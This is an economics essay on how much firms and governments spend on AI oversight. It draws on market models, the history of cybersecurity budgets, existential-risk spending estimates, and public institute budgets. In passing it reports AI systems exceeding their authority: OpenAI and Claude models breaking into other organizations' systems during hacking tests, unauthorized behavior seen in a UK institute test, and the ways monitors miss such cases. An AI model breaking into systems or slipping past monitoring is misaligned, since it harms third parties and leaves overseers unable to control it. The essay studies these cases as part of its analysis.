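The economist Hal Varian showed in *System Reliability and Free Riding* that when protection depends on the total effort of a group, the member with the most to gain relative to its costs makes all the effort, and the others contribute nothing. Suppose, using the Gordon–Loeb numbers, that ten deployers of the same model each face an *L* of $10 million and a *v* of 0.5, and testing by any of them lowers the risk for all. Together they should spend $6.07 million. If each considers only its own loss, they spend a total of $1.24 million, the same amount one firm would spend alone. If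 one of them faced an *L* of $12 million, it would spend $1.45 million and the other nine would spend nothing.

Varian also considered cases where a group's protection depends on its weakest member or on its best one. Filters against weapons advice resemble the weakest-link case, because someone seeking that advice can try several chatbots and needs only one to answer. A careful developer's better filter prevents little harm until its competitors improve theirs. New monitoring methods are closer to the best-effort case. Once one developer publishes a cheaper way to screen conversations, others can copy it. This saves the industry money but gives each company a reason to wait for another to do the research.

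A developer with many customers can reduce free riding by testing a model once and recovering the cost through the prices they all pay. Whether it does depends on how much of the benefit of testing it can charge for.

### Two models of AI markets

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a market in which one developer sells access to an AI model to several competing deployers, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot for customers. The developer first decides how much to spend on making the model safer, then bargains with each deployer over the fee. Each deployer then decides how much to spend on further safety training for its own version, and finally the deployers compete for customers.

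The chatbot's mistakes, such as wrong advice about cancellations, cost a deployer money through penalties or a damaged reputation. More safety training lowers that cost with diminishing returns, according to a formula of the same form as one of Gordon and Loeb's. This spending corrects models rather than monitoring them, but it counts as oversight, and the incentives are similar.

Tsoy finds that competition generally leads deployers to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. A deployer that makes fewer costly mistakes can expand and take sales from others, so each invests partly to win business from the rest, and these efforts largely cancel out. Tsoy's formulas can be used to calculate the size of the effect for five deployers, assuming that the cost of mistakes halves whenever safety training doubles and that the developer's own training doesn't make the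 deployers' training unnecessary.

| Similarity of the deployers' products (0 to 1) | Safety level compared with the best for industry profit | Safety level compared with the best for "market welfare" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53% higher | 3% lower |
| 0.8 | 91% higher | 9% higher |

Market welfare in the main model is industry profit plus what customers gain from the products, but excludes the direct harm that accidents do to customers. Including that harm would raise the socially best level, possibly by a lot, so the 9% isn't evidence that deployers make AI safer than society would want.

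More competition can lower safety. When there are more competitors, each deployer sells less and so earns a smaller return on making its software safer. With a product similarity of 0.5 and a market of fixed size, going from two deployers to five lowers the safety level by 17%. It remains above the level that would maximize the industry's profit, which falls even further.

The developer is more likely to underinvest. Its safety training benefits every deployer, but it has to share the gain with them when they bargain over fees. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, deployers pay by subscription, and the training's value to deployers grows with the square root of its amount, the developer does about a quarter of the safety training that would be best for the industry. The deployers would pay for more, but each negotiates separately and no contract commits them to pay together.

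Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) are much more pessimistic in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that could do most of what people can). They expect computing power and accumulated knowledge to keep lowering the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result remains tied to human time. They therefore expect a growing gap between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check. When automation is cheap but verification is too expensive, a situation they call the "runaway risk zone", it is rational for firms to use AI output without checking it.

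Unverified deployment is a market failure only when the missing check would have been worth its cost to society. For example, an AI agent drafts contracts, and 5% of them contain a serious error that costs the firm $20 and other people $100. A lawyer could find every error for $3 per contract. Checking would save the firm an average of only $1 per contract, so the firm skips it. But it would save society, including the firm, $6 per contract, so the firm ought to do it. If the law made the firm pay for the whole harm, it would hire the lawyer. If checking cost $7, however, skipping it would be the right decision for society too, provided the contracts were worth more than the harm they caused.

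Catalini and colleagues argue that unverified output builds up hidden risks for the economy while firms keep the gains. They want liability rules that make firms bear the rare but severe losses, and they expect a business to develop in selling guarantees on the results of AI work. The price of a guarantee would put a cost on the hidden risk, which managers could compare with the cost of checking. Guarantees would work best for errors like those in the contracts, and worst for harms too large for any guarantor to cover.

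They also expect human oversight to erode. Junior employees learn to judge work by doing routine tasks, so automating those tasks leaves fewer people who can later check the machines. Experts speed up the process when they turn their knowledge into training data.

The two models differ mainly in what they assume.

| Assumption | Tsoy | Catalini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for failures | Deployers, through penalties and lost reputation | Largely people outside the firm |
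| What limits safety | Training data, available at a constant cost | Human time, which stays scarce |
| Kind of failure | Moderate errors that become rarer with more training | Hidden errors that can accumulate and spread |
| Effect of competition | Deployers invest in safety to win sales | Firms deploy without checking to keep up |

Tsoy's model is the better guide where customers notice mistakes quickly, as they do with a travel agency's chatbot. It excludes catastrophic risks, so its result does not apply to a developer's most dangerous models. Catalini and colleagues' assumptions fit agents that work for hours on tasks whose faults may not appear for years.

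Evidence from the software company that He and colleagues studied supports only part of the pessimistic model. Human review fell behind the growing number of code changes, as expected if human attention is scarce, but AI reviewers took over much of the work and the share of changes undone did not rise. Automated checks can also become much cheaper, as Anthropic's classifiers did. If machines can do most of the checking reliably, the cost of verification will fall along with the cost of automation.

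Catalini and colleagues answer that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because both systems may have the same blind spots. Suppose an agent takes 100 harmful actions and a monitor catches 90. A second monitor that independently catches 90% of harmful actions would catch nine of the remaining ten, leaving one. A second monitor trained in much the same way as the first might catch only two, leaving eight. The company would have doubled its spending on monitoring in both cases, and its managers might not know which result they had got. One of the main disagreements between the two views of the future is therefore how far monitors share the blind spots of the models they check.

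### Spending on visible but weak measures

A firm can spend too much on oversight that looks good and still spend too little on effective oversight. Customers, regulators and journalists can see a policy, a certificate or a large safety department much more easily than they can tell whether a monitor works, so firms have a reason to spend money where people will notice.

Suppose a company could buy a safety certificate, a better monitor, or both, for $400,000 each. The certificate would prevent only $50,000 of harm, but it would bring in $1 million of profit from customers who would otherwise choose a competitor. The monitor would save the company $300,000 and other people $900,000, but customers wouldn't notice it. The company therefore buys the certificate and rejects the monitor. This leaves society $350,000 worse off, because the certificate costs more than the harm it prevents and the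 extra profit only moves from one company to another. The monitor would have left society $800,000 better off.

A visible measure such as the certificate can be useful. If only companies with good monitors could pass its tests, it would help buyers find them, and careful providers could charge enough to cover their costs. It doesn't help when a careless company can get the same certificate just as easily.

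Gradient Flow found that AI policies are more common than monitoring. This is consistent with this concern but doesn't prove it, because the difference could be due to cost alone. The approvals without comments at the software company may be another example, because outsiders can't tell from an approval whether the reviewer read the code.

Developers can also be overcautious where mistakes attract publicity. A filter that blocks too many biology questions protects a company from a damaging headline, but most of the harm from its wrongful refusals falls on students and researchers. The same company might spend little on monitoring its internal agents for slow, unauthorized activity, which outsiders would probably never discover. Doubling its oversight budget would do little good if the extra money went to more filtering of the same kind.

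## What the history of cybersecurity spending suggests

Companies connected their computers to the internet in the 1990s, often before they had budgets for protecting them. Security spending has grown ever since, and decades of surveys show roughly how fast. The surveys provide much weaker evidence about why spending grew and whether it worked.

### Spending since the 1990s

No consistent series on security's share of the IT budget covers the whole period. Britain's main survey of security breaches began in the early 1990s and its American counterpart in the mid-1990s, but the American researchers didn't ask about this share until 2004. The earliest comparable figures are British. *IT security becomes a priority for UK boardrooms*, the law firm Pinsent Masons' summary of the 2006 survey, gives average shares of 2% in 2002, 3% in 2004 and 4–5% in 2006. PwC's *Information security breaches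 survey* (2012) put the share at about 8%, roughly the same as in 2010.

The longest yearly series on security's share of IT budgets comes from Thales e-Security and Ponemon Institute's *Global Encryption and Key Management Trends* (2015), and Statista's *Percentage of total IT budgets spent on IT security* (2018) extends it to 2017. A survey by CompTIA, a technology trade association, found much higher shares, according to DVHardware. A worldwide PwC survey found lower ones, at 4% or less for five years, according to Global Security Mag (2014).

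| Year | British businesses | Ponemon | CompTIA | PwC worldwide | IANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 2% | | | | |
| 2004 | 3% | | 12% | | |
| 2005 | | 7.5% | 15% | | |
| 2006 | 4–5% | 7.2% | 20% | | |
| 2010 | about 8% | 8.6% | | 4% or less | |
| 2012 | 8% | 9.1% | | 4% or less | |
| 2014 | | 9.2% | | 4% or less | |
| 2017 | | 10.6% | | | |
| 2020 | | | | | 8.6% |
| 2024 | | | | | 11.9% |
| 2025 | | | | | 10.9% |

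Comparing figures from different columns produces false trends. The Ponemon series rose only about 40% in twelve years, but comparing the British figure of 2% for 2002 with the IANS figure for 2024 gives an apparent sixfold rise.

Even figures in the same column may not be comparable, because the surveys' samples and methods changed. Ponemon's 2005 survey covered only the United States, while the 2014 survey covered ten countries and drew only a sixth of its sample from the US. The British surveys up to 2008 weighted their overall results by company size, but the 2012 survey didn't, and it relied on organizations that chose to take part. Some of the apparent jump from 4–5% to 8% may come from these changes in method.

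The American survey has a similar problem. The share of respondents whose organizations spent more than 10% of the IT budget on security was 8% in 2005, 12.8% in 2009 and 18.6% in 2010, according to two editions of the survey. But in 2010 the Computer Security Institute's *2010/2011 Computer Crime and Security Survey* told respondents to also count security spending from outside the IT department. This could affect the figures a lot, because CIO Insight's *Enterprise Security Spending Trends*, based on a 2011 survey, warned that many companies' security costs are largely hidden under other budget headings.

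The dollar totals show faster growth. Gartner put worldwide security spending at about $75 billion in 2015, and its September 2026 forecast, reported by Software Strategies Blog, is $247.5 billion for 2026. That is growth of about 11% a year before inflation, though Gartner has revised its categories and estimates during that period. In October 2024, *Forecast* (Upadhyay, Contu and colleagues, 2024) projected $183 billion for that year, and Gartner later raised the figure to $193 billion. Comparing the $213 billion forecast for 2025 with the old 2024 figure gives growth of 16%, while using the revised figure gives 10%.

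### What raised spending

Most explanations for this growth come from managers describing their own budgets or from industry analysts looking back. For example, Internet News' *Increased Security Spending Includes Personnel* (2002) reported that the research firm Giga thought the September 11 attacks had led companies to take security management more seriously. Giga also found that companies spent anywhere from 2% to 20% of their IT budgets on security, a range too wide to show the effect of any one event.

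Microsoft's security effort in 2002 is a clearer case of a company reacting to visible damage. The Code Red and Nimda worms had spread through its server software the year before. Microsoft stopped most work on new Windows features for about two months while roughly 8,500 developers trained in security and searched their code for flaws. The company estimated the cost at about $100 million. It later counted fewer serious flaws in the next version of Windows Server than in the previous one over the same length of time after release. Other changes may explain part of the difference, since this is the company's own before-and-after comparison. The money doesn't show up in customers' security ratios because the supplier spent it.

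The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, required executives to vouch for the controls behind their financial reports, and those controls depend on computers. The *2005 CSI/FBI Computer Crime and Security Survey* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2005) found that respondents in eight of 14 sectors thought the law was affecting information security, up from five a year earlier. Yet security's share of IT budgets had barely changed. The law may have made managers more attentive to security before it led them to spend more on it, or the money may have come from audit and legal budgets.

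By 2010, some managers linked regulation to security spending. In the Computer Security Institute survey, 64% of respondents said that complying with regulations had improved their organization's security, but only 34% said it had increased the security budget. 33% said their organization had shifted existing resources to compliance.

California's breach notification law, in force since July 2003, requires organizations to tell Californians when an intruder obtains their unencrypted personal data. Companies could previously keep such breaches secret. Other states adopted similar laws at different times, and Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti used those differences in a 2011 study, which found that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by 6.1% on average. This is stronger evidence than managers' recollections, because a nationwide trend would have affected states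 with and without such laws. But the study measured identity theft rather than security spending, and some of the reduction could have come from consumers who closed their accounts after receiving a notice.

Companies that encrypt personal data can often avoid the duty to notify customers of a breach. In the survey by Thales e-Security and Ponemon Institute, 41% of respondents expected that they would have to notify customers after losing unencrypted data, compared with 22% for encrypted data. Encryption's share of security budgets rose from 9.7% in 2005 to 15.7% in 2014. Multiplying these figures by security's share of IT spending shows that encryption rose from 0.7% to 1.4% of IT spending. That rise accounts for about two-fifths of the increase in security's share. This estimate is rough because the mix of countries surveyed changed, and Thales sells encryption products.

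When respondents chose their top two reasons for encrypting data, 64% cited outside regulations, 41% wanted to reduce the scope of compliance audits, and only 9% wanted to avoid public disclosure after a breach. Compliance audits include those under the card industry's security standard, which dates from December 2004 and binds shops by contract. Shops that ignore it risk fines or losing the ability to take cards. In the Computer Security Institute survey, 42% of respondents said the standard applied to them, but there is no figure for how much it added to their budgets.

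The surveys show little effect from famous breaches. Intruders stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the retailer Target in late 2013, and its chief executive left the following year. In the next set of results, Ponemon's security ratio fell from 9.9% to 9.2%, and Global Security Mag reported that security budgets worldwide had fallen 4% in the PwC survey. This suggests that the breach did not cause a general rush to spend, although these international averages could hide an increase among American retailers. The 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit-reporting company, exposed data on about 147 million people and led to a settlement worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but neither series gives comparable figures for the following years.

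Firms seem to respond more to their own breaches than to other firms'. PwC found that 44% of large British organizations gave staff extra training after their worst breach of the year. Organizations that had suffered a very serious breach spent only 6.5% of their IT budgets on security, below the 8% average, even though most had tightened their defenses afterward. PwC inferred that they had probably spent too little before the breach.

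Ransomware locks a company's files until it pays, so the company can't overlook the loss. The security ratio in the IANS survey rose from 8.6% in 2020 to 11.9% in 2024. During that period, in 2021, a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel supplier. Companies also moved to remote work and used more cloud computing in those years, so the timing alone can't show how much of the rise ransomware caused.

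Insurers can influence security directly by refusing to cover careless companies. In 2005, only 25% of respondents to the survey by Gordon and colleagues had cyber insurance. A decade later, more than 70 insurers sold it in the United States, for an estimated $2 billion in premiums, but Romanosky found no evidence that firms were improving security in response, according to a passage quoted by OODA Loop. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, many insurers began to require specific protections, such as a second step at login. These requirements probably led some firms to buy the protections, although careful firms may also be more likely to buy insurance.

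The newest suspected cause is a 2023 rule from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It requires listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that investors would consider it important. The IANS ratio fell between 2024 and 2025, after the rule took effect, but AI was raising IT budgets at the time. Comparing listed companies with similar private ones would be a better test.

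### What an incident costs the firm

In *Examining the costs and causes of cyber incidents* (2016), Romanosky, a policy researcher at RAND, studied the costs that firms themselves bear. The data came from Advisen, a company that compiles information on corporate losses, and covered 12,000 incidents between 2004 and 2015, according to Insurance Journal (2016). In an interview for NetDiligence's *Data Breach Costs* (2015), Romanosky said that the growth in data breaches was slowing while reports of actual hacks were increasing.

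The typical cyber incident cost a firm less than $200,000, about as much as the firm spent on IT security in a year and 0.4% of its annual revenue. In *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2016) concluded that it often makes business sense to underspend on security and pay for the breaches.

If an incident costs a typical firm $200,000, or 0.4% of revenue, the firm has revenue of $50 million. If it expects one such incident every ten years, its expected loss is $20,000 a year. Doubling its $200,000 security budget would lose money even if the extra spending prevented every incident.

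But the typical cost is a median, which doesn't reflect how expensive the rare disasters are. In Romanosky's data, the median data breach cost $170,000 and the mean was almost $6 million. A firm that wants to minimize its costs over many years should use the mean for firms like itself. At $6 million per breach, a one-in-ten chance each year would mean an expected annual loss of $600,000, three times the security budget in the example. That estimate is too high for a company with $50 million in revenue, because a few very large companies account for much of the mean. The right cost per breach for that company is somewhere between $170,000 and $6 million, and whether it should spend more on security depends on the actual figure.

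In a smaller sample, two losses made up more than 85% of the total. Of the 77 respondents who shared their losses with the Computer Security Institute in 2010, one reported $20 million and another $25 million, while the other 75 averaged less than $100,000 each. The $25 million was reported as a loss of laptops, phones and other mobile hardware, but according to the survey report it might have been something else.

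The best-known competing estimate at the time came from the Ponemon Institute, which surveyed 314 companies and put the average cost of a data breach at $3.5 million in 2014. That figure included business lost because customters left. In Ponemon's 2009 study, indirect costs such as lost business came to $144 per stolen record and direct costs to $60. If the same split held in 2014, the direct cost of a breach would be about $1 million, still at least five times the cost of Romanosky's typical incident. Ponemon also set out to study breaches of roughly 1,000 to 100,000 records, at least in 2009, so its sample left out the smallest ones.

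Later work supports Romanosky's median but suggests that the largest losses matter more. The Cyentia Institute, a security research company, used a newer version of the Advisen data in 2020 and again found a typical loss of about $200,000, but one recorded loss in ten exceeded $20 million. Other estimates are hard to compare because they cover different costs. The *Cost of Cyber Incidents Study* (2024), a review by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists some that cover the whole cost of a breach and others, from the law firm Baker Hostetler, that cover only the investigation. Romanosky's data end before ransomware became a major expense for large companies.

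### What incidents cost the economy

The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the US economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016, or 0.31% to 0.58% of gross domestic product, according to Insurance Journal (2018). Romanosky's 0.4% falls within this range, but it is the cost of one incident as a share of the victim's revenue, not the cost of all incidents as a share of national output.

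The Council relied mostly on the fall in companies' share prices after news of an incident, as SecureWorld (2018) explains. That fall reflects what investors expect the company to lose, including future sales that are hard to count in any other way. The method can overstate the overall cost, because it includes sales that merely move to a competitor, or understate it, because the weeks a customer spends dealing with a stolen identity may not affect the share price. The Council also warned that its figure was probably a small fraction of what a large-scale conflict in cyberspace would cost.

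### Whether spending reduced harm

British businesses had mixed results as security's share of IT budgets rose from 3% in 2004 to 4–5% in 2006. The proportion reporting an incident fell from 74% to 62%, and the total cost to large businesses fell by half. But small businesses suffered 50% more incidents on average, and the estimated cost to all British businesses rose by half, to about £10 billion a year.

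Incidents fell again in the next survey. Out-Law News reported in 2008 that this was partly because businesses no longer treated minor problems like ordinary viruses as breaches that needed managers' attention. By 2012 the share of IT budgets spent on security had reached 8%, yet 93% of large organizations and 76% of small ones reported a breach. The typical large organization detected 54 significant attacks by outsiders in a year, twice as many as in 2010.

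American losses, by contrast, fell without any clear increase in spending. Gordon and colleagues reported that the average loss fell 61% in a year, from $526,010 to $203,606, while security's share of IT budgets stayed about the same. However, the number of respondents who reported their losses more than doubled and total losses fell only 8%, so much of the improvement may reflect a change in who answered.

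Better surveys would not solve the whole problem, because firms that face more attacks also spend more on security. Suppose a bank stops 95 of the 100 serious attacks it faces in a year, while a shop with a much smaller security budget stops three of five. The bank's defenses prevent far more harm, but the bank has five breaches and the shop has two, so a simple comparison would suggest that security spending causes breaches.

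Attackers also adapt by switching targets, which can make spending look more useful than it is. If a criminal group breaks into the two weakest of ten similar companies each year, a company that improves its defenses may escape, but the group will attack another one instead. A study of the improved company would find a large benefit, even though the group still breaks into two companies a year.

Better monitoring can raise the number of known incidents, so companies that bought it might have reported more breaches while suffering fewer. In PwC's 2012 survey, organizations discovered about a third of their worst breaches through routine monitoring and 6% by accident. PwC also reports that a quarter of large organizations and nearly half of small ones did not measure whether their security spending was effective, and only about one in five tried to calculate a return on it.

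The evidence for some specific protections is stronger than the evidence for larger budgets. Notification laws probably reduced identity theft, and searching for flaws in Windows probably made it safer. Neither result shows that doubling a company's security ratio from 5% to 10% would halve its losses.

### Where AI fits the pattern

Several times after the 1990s, companies adopted technology before securing it. In 2012, PwC found that 75% of large British organizations let staff connect phones and tablets to their systems, but only 39% ensured that the data on those devices was encrypted. Among the Computer Security Institute's survey respondents in 2010, about half used cloud computing in some form, while 10% had security tools made for it.

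Organizations also adopted security policies faster than they put them into practice. Only 14% of British businesses had a written security policy in 2000. By 2012, 95% of large organizations and 63% of small ones had one, but only 26% of organizations with a policy thought their staff understood it very well. AI policies have similarly spread faster than monitoring. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after its models broke into other companies' systems in July 2026, which also fits the pattern of organizations adding protection after visible harm.

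The first difference with AI is how fast companies are adopting it. In the combined estimate, the average US firm that uses AI spends about 3% of its AI bill on oversight tools and staff. If that share rose as fast as the British security ratio did between 2002 and 2012, it would take 13 years to reach the 10.9% that companies in the IANS survey spend on security. At the pace of the Ponemon series, it would take about 30 years. Barrero and colleagues found that US firms expected to spend 52% more per employee on AI in 2026 than in 2025. If oversight budgets took a decade to adjust, a very large amount of AI use would have little dedicated oversight in the meantime.

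Protection could spread faster because a few developers supply most of the models that companies use. A fix by one of them can reach millions of people, as Microsoft's work on Windows did, and regulators can inspect a handful of developers more easily than thousands of shops. But an undetected fault also reaches all those users. Developers also can't check whether a claims handler's letter fits the facts of a claim. Such checking accounts for most of the estimated cost of oversight at deployers, and it would still be needed even if every developer monitored its models well.

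Monitoring may also cost less for AI than it has for security, so AI oversight could become effective without ever reaching security's share of the budget. Security teams have long collected more records than they could read. According to the Computer Security Institute, investigators at the telecommunications company Verizon found that 86% of breach victims had evidence of the intrusion in their own logs, but victims almost always missed the warning signs. AI monitors can read every line, and Anthropic has already cut the computing needed for one kind of monitoring by more than 90%.

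The most serious difference is that some AI failures might not allow a second attempt. Learning from losses worked tolerably well in security because most incidents were small enough for the victim to survive and frequent enough for others to learn from. A catastrophe provides no such series of lessons, and its absence from the record is weak evidence of safety. If a disaster has the same independent probability *p* each year, the chance of *n* years without one is

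(1 − p)^n

A short record without a catastrophe rules out very little by itself. If the annual probability of a catastrophe, *p*, were as high as 14%, there would still be a 5% chance of going twenty years without one. Over four years, about as long as chatbots have been in wide use, the chance would be 5% even if *p* were 53%.

Companies can learn some of the same lessons from near misses, which do much less damage, but only if people outside the affected company hear about them. In 2010, a quarter of the organizations that told the Computer Security Institute how they had responded to an incident had informed nobody outside, and fewer than 4% had informed the media. In the 2005 survey, fear of bad publicity was the most common reason for not calling the police. AI companies have the same reason to keep quiet. Breach notification laws don't cover an agent that exceeds its instructions without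 exposing personal data. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but a small failure that is an early sign of a larger one may not be serious enough to count.

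## How much oversight spending would be enough

An organization spends the right amount on AI oversight when another dollar would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm to society. That amount depends on the stakes and on how much harm each dollar prevents, so no fixed percentage of an AI budget is right for every organization. A company that drafts advertisements with AI and a hospital that uses it to suggest drug doses could have identical AI bills and need very different amounts of checking.

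Better monitors don't always justify a bigger budget. Suppose the expected harm to society without monitoring is $20 million. Under the Gordon–Loeb formula from the discussion of markets, the best amount to spend is zero if the first million dollars of monitoring would remove less than about 5% of the risk. The best amount is $5 million if the first million would remove a sixth of the risk, but only $2 million if it would remove four-fifths.

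### Jones's estimate for catastrophic risk

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, tried to calculate the best amount for the largest possible harm, the extinction of humanity. His starting point was the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of gross domestic product (GDP) in the face of a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Jones doesn't think 4% was necessarily the right response, so he built a model of the choice. It has five steps:

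1. US agencies value an average life at about $10 million, or 180 times what an American consumes in a year. Jones assumes that the danger arrives in ten years, when a 40-year-old has 30 years left to live instead of 40. With a small discount for the delay, the ratio falls to about 120.
2. If nobody spends anything on prevention, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of the ten years. Money can remove at most half of that risk.
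3. Removing the avoidable half is therefore worth 0.5% of 120, or about 0.6 of a year's GDP. (The model treats consumption and GDP as the same thing.)
4. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable risk, and spending a second year's GDP would remove half of the remainder.
5. The best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

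Let *v* be the value of a life in years of consumption (about 122 before rounding), *δ* the risk, *φ* the avoidable fraction, *ξ* the fraction of the avoidable risk that a year's GDP would remove, and *T* the number of years. Jones's equation for the best share of GDP, *s*, can then take this form:

(1 − ξ)^(−sT) = −T ln(1 − ξ) × φδv × (1 − s)²

When *s* is zero, the left side is 1 and the right side is 4.2, so the first dollar is well worth spending. As *s* rises, less risk remains for the next dollar to remove, and giving up another dollar of consumption hurts people more. The two sides are equal when *s* is 15.8%.

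This result conflicts with the third step. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs almost 1.6 years of GDP, but removing all the avoidable risk is worth only 0.6 years of GDP. The results probably conflict because the equation in Jones's March 2025 version includes the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. Including the full cost removes the first *T* from the right side, which then starts at 0.42, and the best amount to spend in Jones's main case becomes zero.

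| Assumptions | Best yearly spending by Jones's equation | With all ten years' cost counted |
|---|---|---|
| Main case, 1% risk | 15.8% of GDP | 0 |
| 0.5% risk | 8.3% | 0 |
| 2% risk | 23.2% | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the avoidable risk | 7.2% | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the avoidable risk | 12.5% | 0 |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% | 4.9% |
| 5% risk | 32.6% | 8.3% |
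| 10% risk | 39.5% | 15.8% |

The last column and the last two rows are original calculations. They show that Jones's figures for risks of 0.5% and 1% actually correspond to risks of 5% and 10%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Spending several percent of GDP can therefore still be justified, but only if the risk is much higher than Jones assumed or if we give some weight to people not yet born.

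The least certain assumption is how effective the spending would be. Even by Jones's equation, the best amount falls from 15.8% of GDP to zero if the spending is a fifth as effective as he assumes. He also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of the simulations and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%. Counting the full cost would make it zero in more of them.

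Nobody has measured how effective spending is on this scale. At the $85,000 of GDP per person that Jones uses, 15.8% of US GDP is about $4.6 trillion a year, more than twenty times the estimated total spending of the five leading developers. Jones doesn't specify what the money would buy, and some of it could go to defenses such as vaccines rather than to overseeing AI. His curve is also of little use for judging small, well-chosen programs. If a $10 billion program lowered the risk of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, it would save 3,400 American lives on average, worth about $23 billion in Jones's terms. On his curve, $10 billion buys only an eighth of that reduction.

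A second model, from Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), estimates a different quantity, the most that society should be willing to give up to avoid extinction by AI. They found that this is at least 10% of consumption every year, even if the risk is near the bottom of experts' estimates. The figure assumes that the spending would continue forever and eliminate the risk completely, in a world that AI has made extremely rich. It is therefore an upper limit on spending, and would be a sensible budget only if that amount could buy complete safety.

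### The case without catastrophe

A break-even analysis starts with a program's cost and asks how much good the program would have to do to justify it, which avoids guessing the probability of extinction. RAND, a US policy research organization, published a break-even study of a $10 billion research program in 2026, and the study's case does not depend on catastrophe.

If, for illustration, a $10 billion program produced benefits for five years, it would need to save $2 billion a year to break even, or 0.7% of the $280 billion that US firms expected to spend on AI in 2026. If the research had only a one-in-four chance of success, a successful result would have to be worth $8 billion a year, or 2.9% of that spending. Fewer wrong answers and less time spent checking could plausibly save that much. A break-even figure can't show that a program will reach its target, but the approach is attractive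 because people who disagree about extinction can still discuss whether 2.9% is realistic.

Ordinary failures also matter to countries. Another RAND paper, Brian Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), uses four scenarios to explore how AI accidents could reduce a country's net benefit from the technology. Jackson argues that even a modest advantage in resilience could compound into a decisive competitive edge. On this view, some oversight spending pays for itself through growth.

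A developer has to pay for monitoring again each time its models do more work, and most of the benefit is limited to the systems being monitored. A research result has to be paid for only once, and every developer can then use it. The combined estimate puts the cost of monitors at the five leading developers at $6.7 billion a year. If research halved that cost, it would save more than $3 billion a year, so a $1 billion project with a one-in-three chance of success would, on average, pay for itself in about a year. But research is much riskier than monitoring, since most projects may produce nothing useful, and a new method prevents no harm until somebody pays to run it.

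### Public budgets

Governments also pay for oversight, but their budgets are small. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models, has a budget of $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says the center needs $84 million.

At Anthropic's average personnel cost of about $1.3 million per person a year, $15 million would pay for 11 or 12 people and $84 million for about 65. Government salaries are lower, so the center can employ more people, but it has to recruit many of them from the same small group of specialists.

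Britain spends more on its AI Security Institute, which tests models from the leading developers. The institute said in 2025 that it had £66 million a year, or more than $80 million. That is close to what the Institute for Progress wants for the American center, though Britain's economy is much smaller. The British institute has also found problems, including unauthorized behavior by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 during a hacking test.

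The US government spends far more on AI research in general than on the testing center. *Innovation Lightbulb*, an analysis from the Washington research center CSIS, puts federal spending on non-defense AI research at about $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025. A national commission had recommended $16 billion for that year. The testing center's $15 million budget is less than half a percent of the $3.3 billion, and a $10 billion research program would cost about three times the $3.3 billion. Some of that federal research money may pay for work on reliability and safety, so federal oversight spending may exceed $15 million.

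### Spending and assurance

A large oversight budget doesn't guarantee that anyone knows whether a system is safe. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks of its models and concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend) was low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that conclusion in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

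They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If the risk is low because the model's abilities are weak, a more capable model could be dangerous even with the same oversight budget.

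Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to block publication, though it removed nothing and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. A longer investigation could have found the monitoring better or worse than it appeared from the report.

A large search for security incidents can still miss one, as Anthropic's did. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into other organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search had overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth case. Staff found those transcripts while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million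 that looked most relevant, and found no further cases as serious.

The second search covered about 3,400 times as many transcripts and gives much better assurance. But spending more computing power on the first set would not have revealed the missing case, because the transcript wasn't in it, and the request from outsiders helped more. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, Anthropic had also failed to notice an eleven-month gap in one classifier's coverage. Such a gap might hardly show in a budget, because the budget would still include the cost of building the classifier and running it elsewhere.

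### Ways to raise private spending

Firms may spend too little on oversight because much of the harm falls on others. Governments could respond in several ways. One is liability, which makes firms pay for the harm they cause and doesn't require any official to know the right level of spending. Even imperfect liability can work well. In the earlier example, making a firm pay for half of the harm to others eliminated 89% of the cost of spending too little.

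Liability misses harm that victims can't trace or that a company can't pay for. It can also discourage monitoring, because a company's logs may become evidence against it. A court could counter this by presuming fault when a company has kept no logs.

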